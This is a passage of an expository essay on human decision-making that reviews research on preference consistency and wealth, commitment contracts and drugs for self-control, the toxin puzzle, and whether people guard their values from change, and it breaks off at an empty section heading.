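Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) looked for a connection between consistency and accuracy in the beliefs of 125 academics, nearly all of them economists. They asked about the chances involved in the PSA test, a blood test for prostate cancer, and checked whether each person's answers were consistent with each other and whether they matched the medical evidence. The correlation between consistency and accuracy was zero, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs. But the men's beliefs also didn't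 explain whether they had taken the test. If they decided for other reasons, such as a doctor's advice, the study provides little evidence about the harm that inconsistent beliefs do when people act on them.

### What experienced traders learn

The endowment effect is people's tendency to value something more because they already own it. Suppose an experimenter randomly gives half of a group mugs and the other half chocolate bars, then lets everyone swap. If 70% of people prefer mugs, then 30% of those with mugs and 70% of those with chocolate should want to swap, which is half the group. The total is half whatever percentage of people prefer mugs. In experiments like this, fewer than half swap.

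List (2003), in *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?*, studied people in two real markets and found that the endowment effect weakened as they gained experience. List also tested whether people who don't get attached to their possessions are simply more likely to become traders, and concluded that experience itself caused much of the decline.

It is less clear what the traders had learned. Engelmann and Hollard (2010) separate uncertainty about which item one wants from uncertainty about trading itself. Someone unused to trading may keep the mug because they suspect a catch in the offer. Engelmann and Hollard expected uncertainty about trading to matter more, and their experiment, which varied it separately, supported this.

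If so, the endowment effect is partly caution. People who refuse every swap will often be stuck with the item they like less, but nobody can run a money pump on them, because they won't make the first trade.

### Scoring consistency

To find out whether inconsistent people do worse in life, researchers need to measure how inconsistent each person is. A common measure, devised by the economist Sydney Afriat, uses people's spending. Suppose a shopper spends $10 on fruit each week:

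| Week | Apple | Pear | Shopper buys | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $1 | $2 | 2 apples, 4 pears | $8 |
| Second | $2 | $1 | 4 apples, 2 pears | $8 |

In the first week the shopper chose two apples and four pears, although four apples and two pears would have left them $2 for more fruit. In the second week they chose four apples and two pears, although the other basket would have left them $2. If the shopper always prefers more fruit to less, no fixed ranking of baskets fits both choices.

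Afriat's efficiency index measures how serious the contradiction is. It is the largest fraction of the real budgets at which the contradictions would disappear. With $8 a week instead of $10, the shopper could not have bought the other basket with money left over, so the index is 0.8. A shopper with no contradictions scores 1, and Afriat proved that some utility function then fits all of their choices.

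However, that function doesn't have to be an expected utility. In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) used the index in an experiment where people divided points between two accounts, each with an even chance of being the one that paid out. Somebody who always put everything in the first account would score a perfect 1, because they would be ranking the options by the size of that account. But whenever they could have put more points in the second account, choosing it instead would have given them the same chance of a larger prize. Of the 1,182 participants, 29 came close to always putting everything in the first account.

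Buchak's cautious chooser would also score 1, since the test doesn't require choices to satisfy independence. Allais's choices might therefore do people no harm, even if low scores turned out to be very harmful.

### Consistency and household wealth

Choi and colleagues recruited their subjects from a panel designed to represent Dutch-speaking households in the Netherlands. Each person made 25 choices online and was paid for one of them at 25 euro cents a point. The average score was 0.881, which means the budgets had to shrink by about 12% on average to remove a person's contradictions. People with more education or higher incomes scored better, and older people scored worse.

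The researchers then compared the scores with household wealth, using the score of whoever managed the household's money. Their main analysis covered 517 households. Among households with similar incomes, education, occupations and families, a score one standard deviation (about 0.13) higher was associated with 18% more wealth. Other versions of the analysis gave figures from 15% to 19%. For a household with the study's median wealth of €93,000, 18% is about €17,000.

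The estimate is rather imprecise. When Choi and colleagues measured wealth in euros instead of percentages, which let them include households in debt, the result fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

The online experiment paid only a few euros, too little to affect anyone's wealth, so the score must reflect something about how people handle money elsewhere. Each standard deviation increase in the score was associated with a rise of about 5 percentage points in the likelihood of owning a home, which Dutch tax rules strongly favour. High scorers may therefore have been better at choosing financial products, which is quite different from avoiding a money pump.

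Some other trait may make people both wealthy and consistent. Choi and colleagues accounted for past income, attitudes to risk, conscientiousness and how long people expected to live, and the estimate hardly changed. It fell somewhat when they added a test of cognitive reflection. But researchers can't measure every trait, and people who pay attention to dull tasks might both do well in the experiment and manage their money well. Wealth could also improve the scores, since people with investments get more practice at dividing money between risky accounts.

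Choi and colleagues also calculated a stricter score, which penalised people for putting more points in the more expensive account as well. The average fell to 0.733. The stricter score did no better at predicting wealth, and it added almost nothing to the prediction once they knew someone's ordinary score. If each step closer to an ideal chooser made people richer, we might have expected the stricter score to predict wealth better.

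### Can anything make people more consistent?

A trial in Malawi gives better evidence about cause, though only for the effect of schooling on consistency. J-PAL's *The Impact of Secondary Education on Economic Decision-Making in Malawi* summarises the trial, which Hyuncheol Bryant Kim and colleagues published in 2018. In 2012 the researchers chose classrooms at random and offered the girls in them a year's school fees and a small cash allowance, together worth about $70. Four years later they asked 2,812 young women, who had been in grades 9 and 10, to divide money between risky options or between earlier and later dates.

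Girls who received the offer in grade 9 made choices that were 3.3 percentage points more consistent in the risk tasks and 3.1 points more consistent in the time tasks. The offer had no effect on the choices of girls who were in grade 10. It also helped the younger girls' schooling more, reducing their risk of dropping out by 8.3 percentage points.

This fits the idea that schooling improves consistency, but the cash may have helped in other ways, and total years of schooling didn't change across the two grades. Changes in preferences, cognitive ability and personality accounted for only about a third of the improvement. We also can't tell from the trial whether the more consistent young women ended up better off.

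Practice at trading may have a similar effect. In *Bounding the Impact of Market Experience on Rationality*, List and Millimet (2005) studied more than 380 children and teenagers, gave some of them market experience, and tested their consistency in much the same way as Choi and colleagues. Berg, Eckel and Johnson (2010), in *Inconsistency Pays?*, report that this experience made inconsistent choices less likely, but add that nobody showed the inconsistency had done harm.

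### Consistently impatient

Berg and colleagues found that inconsistent people can even earn more. In their experiment, 881 Canadians made 40 choices between earlier and later payments and 32 choices involving risk. Those whose patience changed with the dates had higher expected earnings than those whose patience stayed the same.

This happened because most of the consistent people were consistently impatient or consistently cautious. For example, one choice was between $65 today and $75.83 in a month, and another offered the same amounts a year later. Someone who takes the $65 both times is consistent, but gets $10.83 less than an inconsistent person who takes the $65 today but would wait for the larger sum next year. When Berg and colleagues compared five choices about today with the same five a year away, the most common pattern among consistent people was never to wait.

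A consistently impatient person who wants the money now would still do better to choose the later payment if they can borrow at 20% a year. They could borrow $65 today, repay about $66.08 when the $75.83 arrives, and keep the remaining $9.75. They would have $65 today either way, so turning down the later payment is a mistake by their own standards, though no test of consistency would detect it.

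This defence of using money as the measure works less well for risk. A cautious person who accepts a lower average for more security is getting what they want. Inconsistent people still earned more after Berg and colleagues accounted for how much risk people took, but that doesn't mean they were more satisfied.

Berg and colleagues also count too many people as violating expected utility theory. Of the 553 people they classify this way, 422 qualify because of two choices. A typical person in this group takes a sure $60 over an even chance of $120 or nothing, but gives up the $60 for an even chance of $80 or $40. Berg and colleagues say no such person can be maximising expected utility, but someone could be if $0, $40, $60, $80 and $120 had utilities of 0, 50, 60, 75 and 90. The sure $60 would then be worth 60, the first gamble 45 and the second 62.5, so both choices would maximise expected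 utility. These utilities are a little odd, because the step from $60 to $80 adds more than the step from $40 to $60, but they break no axiom. The finding that violators earned more is therefore partly based on people who may not have violated the theory.

The findings about time don't have this problem. They aren't mainly about present bias, though, since 403 of the 758 people who were inconsistent about time became more patient in some comparisons and less patient in others. The results show that becoming consistent can be expensive for someone who settles on the wrong preferences, such as an impatience that costs them $10.83 every time. Berg and colleagues don't claim that people who are inconsistent about time are generally better off.

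### Losses that people don't notice

Laboratory experiments may underestimate the cost of inconsistency because they make the losses easy to see. In an experiment like Chu and Chu's, the trades follow one another quickly, and the subject ends up back where they started but with less money. A business that profits from its customers' mistakes has no reason to make their losses this obvious.

Suppose a credit card charges no interest for six months and 2% a month after that. A customer borrows $1,000, intending to repay it in time, but keeps putting it off. After six months they start losing about $20 a month, and they may not connect the loss with a decision they made half a year earlier. If they take three months to notice, they have lost about $60. One person can bear that, but a lender with 100,000 such customers has made about $6 million. The lender can then advertise to new customers,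 so it can keep profiting even if nobody falls for the same offer twice.

People do make clear mistakes with credit. Choi and colleagues cite work by Agarwal and colleagues (2009), who found that some credit card users made balance-transfer choices that left them worse off regardless of their preferences. Younger and older people did this more often than middle-aged people. Some of them may just have misread an offer, which doesn't violate any expected-utility axiom.

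Competition gives customers some protection, because a rival can attract them with a simpler card, but only if they realise what their current card is costing them. The borrower who keeps putting off repayment may understand the offer fully and still need some way to make themselves pay on time.

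## Can people bind their own future choices?

A borrower who keeps putting off repaying a credit card debt could hand a friend $500 and tell them to keep it if the debt isn't cleared by June. Economists call arrangements like this commitment devices. An idealised agent wouldn't need the friend, because it could rewrite its own way of choosing. People have cruder means, and economists have tested several in field trials.

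### A savings account with a lock

*Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006) reports the best-known trial, which the researchers ran with a rural bank in the Philippines. They designed an account that paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary one, but customers couldn't withdraw anything until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. The bank made exceptions only for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area. Someone who always kept to their plans would have no reason to accept this restriction.

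The researchers randomly assigned 1,777 current or former customers to three groups, then surveyed them. The bank's marketers offered one group the new account, encouraged another to save in the ordinary way, and left the third alone. Of the 710 people who received the offer, 202 (28%) opened an account. Women were more likely to open one if they had reversed their preferences in the survey, for example by choosing 200 pesos today over 300 in a month, but 300 in seven months over 200 in six. For men, the link was weak and could be due to chance.

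After a year, people assigned to the offer had saved an average of 411 pesos (about $8) more than those left alone. This difference was about 80% of what they had started with, and the average includes people who never opened the account. The estimate is imprecise, and the average gain over the group that received only encouragement could be due to chance. But people assigned to the offer were 6.4 percentage points more likely than the encouraged group to increase their savings by at least a fifth, which is harder to attribute to chance.

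The lock restricted withdrawals but didn't require further deposits, and half of the accounts received none after the opening 100 pesos. Of the 62 customers who chose a target amount, only six reached it within the year. A customer could also get around the lock by borrowing the missing amount for five minutes, showing it to the bank and withdrawing everything, though Ashraf and colleagues saw no evidence that anybody did.

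### Betting against a cigarette

The same bank later offered smokers a harsher contract. In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) recruited 2,000 smokers, mostly by having marketers approach them in the street, and offered the contract to 781 chosen at random. Those who signed paid at least 50 pesos into an account that earned no interest and could add more every week. Six months later, the bank returned the money to those who passed a urine test for nicotine and gave all of it to charity if they failed or didn't take the test.

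Only 83 people signed, and they put in about 550 pesos on average, roughly what they would have spent on cigarettes in that time. Of these, 54 failed. Still, the offer seems to have helped. In a surprise test at twelve months, when nobody had money at stake, smokers who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, about 9% to 15% of whom passed. The ranges reflect different assumptions about people whom the testers couldn't find or who refused the test.

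The contracts can't easily explain the whole effect. Even an effect of 3.4 percentage points would mean about 27 extra non-smokers among the 781, but only 21 of the people who signed passed the twelve-month test, and some of those would have quit anyway. Perhaps the offer encouraged some people who didn't sign, or perhaps part of the estimate is due to chance.

The effect often wore off among those who did sign. Of the 29 who passed at six months, 15 failed at twelve. One woman worked in a bar where customers kept offering her cigarettes, and she had resisted for fear of losing her savings. She got the money back and relapsed after about a year.

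### Penalties too small to work

Losing a deposit might be a fair price for a serious attempt to quit. In *When Commitment Fails*, John (2018) found stronger evidence that people choose contracts that harm them. This trial, also in the Philippines, involved 913 people in low-income areas. Half, chosen at random, could open an account that required regular deposits and set their own penalty for missing them. According to a World Bank blog post about the trial, customers who fell three deposits behind lost the account and paid the penalty, which went to charity. Another quarter of the participants could open an account with a lock like the one in the earlier trial.

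About 27% of those offered the account with regular deposits took it. By the goal date each person had set, typically about four months later, people offered this account had saved an average of 429 pesos more than the control group, while those offered the lock had saved 148 pesos more. But 55% of the people who opened the account with regular deposits defaulted and paid penalties of 150 to 300 pesos, about a day's wage. Most customers either stopped right after the opening deposit or completed the whole plan. If bad luck had caused the defaults, we would expect more people to have stopped partway through.

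John suggests that people knew they had a problem but underestimated it. Suppose that making a deposit means giving up 100 units of enjoyment now for 150 later, and that the saver values anything later at half its worth. They will save only if 0.5 × (150 + the penalty for not saving) is at least 100, so the penalty has to be at least 50. But if they expect to value later things at 60%, they will calculate that a penalty of 17 is enough. They choose 20 to be safe. When the deposit is due, saving is worth only 0.5 × 170 = 85 to them, less than the 100 they would give up, so they don't save and they lose the 20. They could have avoided this by choosing a very large penalty, but then an illness or a week without work might ruin them.

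The data fit this explanation fairly well. People who seemed more aware of their own inconsistency were less likely to open the account, but those who did chose higher penalties and defaulted less. In most of the other trials that John reviews, fewer than half of the people who committed themselves followed through. For instance, only 20% of people who placed commercial bets on their own weight loss won them.

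Some people may not understand the commitment contracts they sign. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022) offered gym members a choice between a sum of money with no conditions and a contract that paid the same sum only if they went often enough. Many chose the contract, and went to the gym more. But about half of them also chose a contract that paid only if they went *less* often, and a person struggling against laziness has no reason to penalise themselves for exercising. Some probably misjudged what the contracts were worth, or said yes to whatever seemed virtuous or expected. So high take-up isn't good evidence that people know they need to be restrained.

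### Why commitment is rare

Outside experiments, few people pay to restrict themselves. In *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?*, Laibson (2015) points out that the market has produced very few commitment contracts without the help of behavioural economists or their students. He shows that this scarcity can be consistent with present bias, even though present bias is supposed to create a demand for such contracts.

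In the model, someone has to do a task that takes an hour, such as joining a pension plan. Each day of delay costs them L. The hour itself costs them more on busy days than on quiet ones, and they learn how much only when the day comes. They multiply all later costs by β, so a β below 1 represents present bias. They do the task on the first day when the hour costs no more than

c* = β(L + V),

where V is the total cost they can expect from tomorrow onwards if they wait. The alternative is to bind themselves in advance to do it on the first day, whatever the hour costs.

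In Laibson's example, each day of delay costs $5 (L), the present-bias parameter β is 0.7, and the hour needed for the task is equally likely to cost anything from $0 to $40. The person acts on the first day when the hour costs less than about $14.70. On average, the hour then costs $7.34 and the delay costs $8.63, for a total of $15.97. The lowest possible average total is $15, which a person without present bias would achieve, so procrastination costs this person less than a dollar. A binding deadline would raise the total to $20, the average cost of an hour, or about $4 more than with no deadline.

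A deadline is more useful when days are much alike. The table compares the two cases, and adds what a partly naive person would expect, who thinks their later β will be 0.85 when it will really be 0.7:

| What the hour may cost | Real cost if left free | Cost a partly naive person expects if left free | Cost with a binding deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 to $40 | $15.97 | $15.23 | $20 |
| $15 to $25 | $23.07 | $20.72 | $20 |

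In the second row, the deadline saves $3.07, but the partly naive person expects it to save only 72 cents. Laibson roughly estimates that setting up the contract costs $5 in money and trouble. At that cost, neither this person nor someone who predicted their own behavior perfectly would set one up.

These figures are for a single task with modest losses, and the case for commitment could be much stronger for someone with an addiction. John reviews a trial with drinkers in India in which 49% chose payments that depended on passing a breath or blood test for alcohol when the choice was free, and 32% did when it cost them money. The commitment devices that people use every day tend to be cheap. In a 2018 lecture, Laibson gave the examples of software that blocks websites and deleting a distracting app.

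People can also benefit from restrictions without understanding why they need them. Laibson's *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium* (2018) suggests that they may join organisations whose members have done well. Someone might choose an employer with strict deadlines because its staff seem satisfied, and get more done there without learning that they procrastinate.

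### An intention that nobody can form

It would be even simpler to decide once and stick to the decision. A resolute chooser can do this, but the philosopher Gregory Kavka found a case in which it seems impossible. In *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983), an eccentric billionaire offers you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The billionaire will pay you $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will detect whether you have that intention. Once you have the money, you are free to change your mind and keep it without drinking the toxin.

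You can't get the million by planning to collect it and then not drink the toxin. If that is your plan at midnight, you don't intend to drink it, and the scanner will show this. A million dollars is worth a day's illness, so perhaps you should really plan to drink it. But you can foresee that by tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking won't change that. You will then have a good reason not to drink and no reason to do it. Knowing this, you can't seriously expect to go through with it.

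You might try to give yourself a reason to drink the toxin by signing away your fortune to a political party you detest if you don't drink it, or by hiring someone to kill you if you don't. The billionaire's contract forbids such arrangements, as well as hypnosis and deliberately forgetting the facts, so you can only keep telling yourself that you will drink it.

Kavka concludes that we can't intend whatever we like, just as we can't believe whatever we like. Intentions depend on reasons for the action, and here all the reasons are for intending to drink the toxin, not for drinking it. Parfit's stranded motorist has a similar problem when promising to pay for a lift. An agent that could rewrite itself would install a disposition to drink the toxin, suffer for a day and be rich. Kavka accepts that a person who took pride in never releasing themselves from promises to themselves could do something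 similar, but he thinks such people are strange.

### Resolutions

The philosopher Michael Bratman argued that people can resolve to resist temptation even if they can't intend what they will have no reason to do. A drinker who plans in the morning to stay sober knows that by evening drinking will seem better. In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1998), he proposed that a person who makes plans should care how they will look back on a decision once the plan is over. The drinker will be glad the next morning if they stayed sober and will regret it if they drank, which gives them a reason to keep to the plan even while they would rather have the drink. Someone who drinks the toxin will look back on a pointless day of illness, so by the same test they should change their mind.

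Bratman's test gives plausible answers in both cases, but it favours the person's later judgment. A drinker might be glad the next morning to have stayed sober and, years later, wish they had gone to more parties. The test doesn't settle which of these judgments should count.

In *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), Richard Holton focuses less on later regret than on whether to reconsider at all. He describes a resolution as an intention formed to withstand desires that a person expects to have later. Temptation often changes what people think as well as what they want, so a drinker who reconsiders a resolution at six o'clock will probably find good arguments for a drink. It can therefore be rational to have a habit of not reconsidering. The drinker may recall the resolution but shouldn't weigh it up afresh. Holton accordingly describes weakness of will as giving up resolutions too readily,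 rather than as acting against one's best judgement.

A habit of not reconsidering resolutions can also keep people committed to bad ones. Someone who has resolved to run every morning should reconsider after injuring a knee but not because the morning is cold, and they need to be able to tell these cases apart. The habit may take effort too. Holton drew on experiments suggesting that willpower weakens with use, but a large 2016 replication mostly failed to find this effect. His advice about when to reconsider doesn't depend on those experiments, but it does need evidence that people can follow it.

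### If-then plans

The nearest thing to evidence that people can bind their own future choices comes from the psychologist Peter Gollwitzer's work on implementation intentions, which are plans of the form "if X happens, I will do Y". For example, someone might decide to go straight to the gym when they leave work on Monday, rather than just resolve to exercise more. The situation should then prompt the action without further deliberation.

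In 2006 Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran combined 94 tests of such plans and found an average effect of 0.65 standard deviations. With an effect that large, a typical person with a plan would do better than about 74% of people without one. In 2024 Sheeran, Gollwitzer and Olivia Listrom extended the analysis to 642 tests and found effects from 0.27 to 0.66, depending on the kind of outcome. The plans worked better for people who were strongly motivated and who rehearsed them.

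Large field trials have found smaller effects. In a trial published in 2011, Katherine Milkman and colleagues sent a company's employees reminders about free flu vaccinations. Among employees whose reminder asked them to write down a date and time, 37% got vaccinated, compared with 33% of those who got a plain reminder. That is a worthwhile gain from one added line of print, but a flu vaccination happens once and few people are tempted to back out. The researchers who later studied gym contracts ran an experiment with 877 people in which they asked gym members to plan their visits for two weeks. The plans had no effect on attendance, although most of the members thought that planning helped.

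If-then plans seem to help mostly with forgetting and missed opportunities. They are less promising for a borrower who remembers the debt every month and would rather spend the money.

### Drugs that change the desire

A person who can't rely on contracts or resolutions might take a drug that makes giving in to temptation unpleasant. Disulfiram, which doctors have prescribed for alcoholism since around 1950, blocks an enzyme that the body uses to break down alcohol, so a drink soon causes flushing, nausea and a pounding heart. The patient may want a drink as much as ever but knows it will make them ill. The drug is a commitment device like the smokers' deposit, but with a physical penalty.

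A 2014 analysis of 22 trials by Marilyn Skinner and colleagues supports this comparison. Disulfiram worked when patients knew they were taking it, but did no better than placebo in blind trials, where patients on placebo had the same reason to fear a drink. Patients can also get out of the commitment by stopping the tablets and waiting up to two weeks until it is safe to drink, so families and clinics sometimes watch them take the tablets.

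Semaglutide, a drug for diabetes and obesity, may reduce the desire to drink. Doctors noticed that some patients on it or similar drugs lost interest in alcohol. Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues (2025) tested this in a nine-week double-blind trial, published as *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*. HealthDay reports that the 48 participants were not seeking treatment, so the results are unlikely to reflect a determination to quit.

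Craving fell more with low doses of semaglutide than with placebo. The estimated effect was −0.39, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.73 to −0.06, so the true effect could be substantial or very small. People on the drug also drank less on days when they drank, and less in a laboratory session where alcohol was available. But they drank on just as many days, and their average consumption over all days did not clearly fall. Among smokers, those on semaglutide also cut down more on cigarettes, though nobody had asked them to.

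A larger trial followed in April 2026. *Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder* (Klausen, Justesen and colleagues, 2026) studied patients who also had obesity. According to NEJM Clinician, about 100 people who wanted treatment received cognitive behavioural therapy and either a higher dose or a placebo for 26 weeks, and the results support using semaglutide. Heavy drinking also fell in the placebo group, from 17 days a month to 13, so some of patients' improvement on the drug probably comes from the therapy or from having decided to get help.

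Results for related drugs are mixed. Only 58 of the 127 patients in an earlier trial of exenatide completed the treatment, and *Glucagon-like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists and Alcohol Use Outcomes* reports that the drug did not reduce heavy drinking overall. The same review describes a trial in which people on dulaglutide drank about 29% less than those on placebo.

It isn't certain that these drugs work by reducing the appeal of alcohol. *When weight-loss drugs reduce drinking*, an editorial from 2026, says the benefit might come from changes in the brain's reward system, from weight loss, or from aversion caused by the treatment. If aversion is the main cause, semaglutide is more like disulfiram than it seems. But if the drug weakens craving, it makes resisting alcohol less unpleasant, which a penalty can't do. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, the diner with a mild craving still finds it hard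 to resist the hamburger, and a weaker craving would make that easier.

Semaglutide can't target a single desire. It reduces appetite for food as well as alcohol, and nobody can adjust it to remove the wish for a fifth glass while leaving the pleasure of the first. The patient also has to keep taking it, but because the injection is weekly, they can take it on a calm morning and not have to decide again at every party.

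### Foresight, exactness and cost

The idealised agent foresees what a change to its future choices will do, makes exactly the change it intends and pays nothing for it. Cost partly explains why people don't do the same, since a $5 set-up fee can be enough to deter them in Laibson's model. But the banks in the Philippines charged little or nothing to open a commitment account, and most people offered one still declined.

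Inexact tools better explain why people who know themselves well may refuse to commit. The person whose hour may cost anything from $0 to $40 wants a rule that makes them do the task on the first day when the hour costs $20 or less, not a deadline. An idealised agent could adopt that rule and lower its expected cost from $15.97 to $15. A person can't put it in a contract, because nobody else can check what their hour is worth on a given day. They have to choose between a deadline that costs $20 and procrastinating, which costs less.

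Poor foresight hurts people most when they do commit. The savers who defaulted might have kept their contracts if they had chosen a larger penalty, but they chose one that was too small because they misjudged themselves. Defaulting is expensive, but it gives them better evidence of how they behave than they had when they signed. Before signing again, they could set a penalty large enough to have stopped them last time, and they shouldn't sign if they can't afford to risk that much.

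## Do people protect their values from change, and should they?

A saver who signs a commitment contract restricts their later actions but doesn't change what they want. An idealised agent that judges the future by its present goals would usually refuse to change those goals. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. Gandhi doesn't want anyone to die and knows that he would kill people if he took the pill, so he refuses it, even though he might enjoy killing afterwards.

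### Selling pacifism one per cent at a time

In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, Scott Alexander makes Gandhi a more tempting offer. Each pill now lowers his reluctance to kill by only one percentage point and comes with $1 million, which he could give to charity. At 99% of his original reluctance, he would behave almost as before, so he accepts. Suppose he is willing to go down to 95% and takes five pills. He now cares slightly less about pacifism, so he is willing to go down to 90%. If he keeps accepting further five-point drops in this way, he will take all 100 pills and end up with $100 million and no reluctance to kill.

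Gandhi wrongly thinks he will stop at 95%. Suppose instead that at each level he correctly predicts what he will do at lower ones. At 5% or below, he would go all the way to zero. At 6%, he knows that one more pill would lead him to zero, and he won't accept a six-point drop, so he stops. Between 7% and 11%, he can safely go down to 6%. At 12%, one pill would lead him down to 6%, another six-point drop, so he stops there too. The same reasoning makes every multiple of six a stopping point, so if he starts at 100%, he takes four pills and stays at 96%.

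He can rely on this only if he knows exactly how all the later Gandhis would choose. If the one at 6% accepted a six-point drop, every stopping point above zero would move up by one point. A Gandhi who had gone down to 96% would then slide to 91%.

Alexander suggests that Gandhi set a fixed limit before he starts. He could swear to take only five pills, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. Alexander calls such a limit a Schelling fence, after the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people coordinate by choosing obvious options. For example, someone playing a computer game late at night can keep telling themselves that ten more minutes won't matter, but midnight is an obvious place to stop. If they play past it, they have no equally obvious place to stop. The limit works much like Ainslie's personal rules, but it also has to hold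 after Gandhi's values have changed, so an oath is enough only if the pills don't weaken his respect for oaths.

### What people are reluctant to change

People seem to guard some parts of themselves. Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008), in *Preferences for psychological enhancements*, asked healthy young people about taking drugs to improve their own traits. They were much more reluctant to improve traits they considered fundamental to who they were, such as social ease, than less fundamental ones, such as concentration. *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008) reports that people rated reflexes and rote memory as the least fundamental traits, and empathy and kindness as the most. Their most common worry about the drugs was authenticity. People who don't regard a craving as part of themselves may not have this worry about taking a drug to reduce it.

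This reluctance differs from Gandhi's. He refuses the pill because it would damage what he cares about. But someone who cares about other people would probably help them more after taking a drug that increased kindness, so their current values give them a reason to take it. They might still refuse because they distrust the drug or think they are kind enough already.

Advertising slogans also affected the answers. When a slogan described a drug as enabling a person's fundamental self instead of enhancing it, people became more interested in improving a fundamental trait, and their preference for improving less fundamental ones disappeared. The slogan contained no new information about the drug's effects, so it shouldn't have mattered to someone who was protecting their goals.

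People may be trying to stay the same person, which is a different aim from serving their present values. Strohminger and Nichols (2014), in *The essential moral self*, asked 148 Americans about Jim, who has a partial brain transplant after an accident. On a scale from 1 to 7, where higher numbers meant stronger disagreement that the patient was still Jim, the average was 2.3 if his mind was unaffected. It was 3.7 if he lost his memories of his life and 4.8 if he lost his moral conscience. In a second study, 209 people rated how much a pill would change someone if it permanently removed a single trait, from 0% for the same person to 100% for a completely different one:

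| Kind of trait removed | Average change |
|---|---|
| Moral | 61% |
| Personality | 52% |
| Desires and preferences | 40% |
| Memories | 39% |
| Perception | 38% |

We can't infer from these ratings which pills people would refuse. Removing psychopathy scored 74%, more than the 64% for removing empathy, though most people would presumably recommend only the first. *Investigating the Moral Self* reports that both moral improvement and moral decline disrupt people's sense that someone is the same person more than memory loss does. So a cruel man who wanted to become kind might have to choose between staying the same person and becoming someone he thought was better.

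### Expecting to stay the same

Most changes in people's values happen gradually, and people have to expect a change to resist it. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson argued in *The End of History Illusion* (2013) that they usually don't. In one of their studies, 2,717 adults rated the importance of ten values, such as security and success. They then gave either the ratings they would have given ten years earlier or the ones they expected to give ten years later. The researchers compared the change people predicted with the change remembered by people a decade older (30-year-olds with 40-year-olds, for example) and found that the predicted change was smaller.

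Quoidbach and colleagues think this leads people to make bad decisions. They asked some people what they would pay now to see their current favourite band in ten years, and others what they would pay to see the band that had been their favourite ten years ago. The first group said $129 on average, and the second said $80. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, doubts that this comparison is fair, because people may already have seen their old favourites many times or disliked their later albums.

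The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg also pointed out a statistical problem with the ratings. *Reflecting on the end of history illusion illusion* (2013) gives the example of someone who scores 50 out of 100 for extraversion and expects to change by 15 points, but doesn't know in which direction. They expect to score either 35 or 65, so their best single prediction is the average, 50. That looks like a prediction of no change, even though they expect to change by 15 points.

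Quoidbach and colleagues also asked 7,130 people whether five of their preferences, such as their favourite food and their best friend, had changed or would change. Direction doesn't matter here, but a similar problem arises. Someone who thinks each preference has a 40% chance of changing should expect two changes out of five. But "the same" is still the more likely answer to each question, so they may predict no changes. People had answered on a four-point scale from "certainly the same" to "certainly different", which the researchers reduced to two answers. On the original scale, the effect was only about a third as large.

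The researchers avoided this problem by asking another 1,163 people how much they had changed, or would change, "as a person". People again predicted less change than those a decade older remembered, though the older people might have exaggerated how much they had changed.

Following people over time is a better test. Busseri and Harris (2020), in *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'*, compared Americans' predictions of their own life satisfaction with their ratings nine years later. They found that 36% had expected too little change, 38% were accurate, and 26% had expected too much. Life satisfaction isn't a value, but Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, studied something closer to character. The 887 Americans they surveyed rated personality traits as changing less over a lifetime than nearly anything else on a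 list that included health, income and self-esteem. Records of 166,971 people showed that average personality changed about as much as many of those things. People seem to overestimate how stable character is, but it remains unclear how well they foresee changes in their own values.

### Choices that change the chooser

Sometimes people know that a choice is likely to change what they value. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches people something they could learn only by having it and changes what they care about. Her main example is having a first child. In *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (Paul, 2019), she also imagines Dracula offering to turn someone into a vampire. The person's friends who have become vampires all recommend it, but the bite may have given them the tastes that make them like being vampires.

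Paul (2015), *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, compares a prospective parent to Mary, a scientist in a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary has spent her life in a black-and-white room and knows all the science of colour, but until she leaves she can't know what seeing red is like, or whether she will find it delightful or frightening. Paul argues that people who have never had a child are equally unable to know what having one will be like. If they want to decide based on what it will be like, they can't assign a utility to parenthood, so they can't calculate an expected utility. A cautious rule such as "choose the option with the least bad worst outcome" doesn't help, because they would still need to know how bad the outcomes were.

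The philosopher Richard Pettigrew replies in *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory I* (2014) that people can treat an unknown utility like any other unknown fact. In his example, someone who has never eaten Vegemite thinks its utility for them is equally likely to be −100, −50, 10, 20 or 30. The average is −18, so if not eating it has a utility of 0, they can conclude, without knowing what it tastes like, that they shouldn't eat it.

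People can also learn from what others say, even when not everyone is honest. Suppose 60% of parents are glad they had children and say so, and half of the rest say so too because people expect it of them. Someone who hears a parent say they are glad should then go from 60% to 75% confident that the parent is glad. The listener still has to judge how similar they are to that parent, but patients face the same problem when they choose a medicine. Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa argue in *Expecting the Unexpected* that partial knowledge from similar experiences is often sufficient too.

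This seems a good answer to the problem of not knowing. Paul can still object that people want to make such a personal decision by imagining their own future rather than consulting statistics. But this objection is about how the decision feels, and it doesn't show that people can't make it rationally.

The change in values is harder to handle. Even if a woman knew exactly how she valued her career now and how she would value her child later, she would have two utility functions, and expected utility theory has no rule for choosing between them. Bykvist asks whether to consult your present career-driven self or the family-oriented person you expect to become.

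### A say for every self

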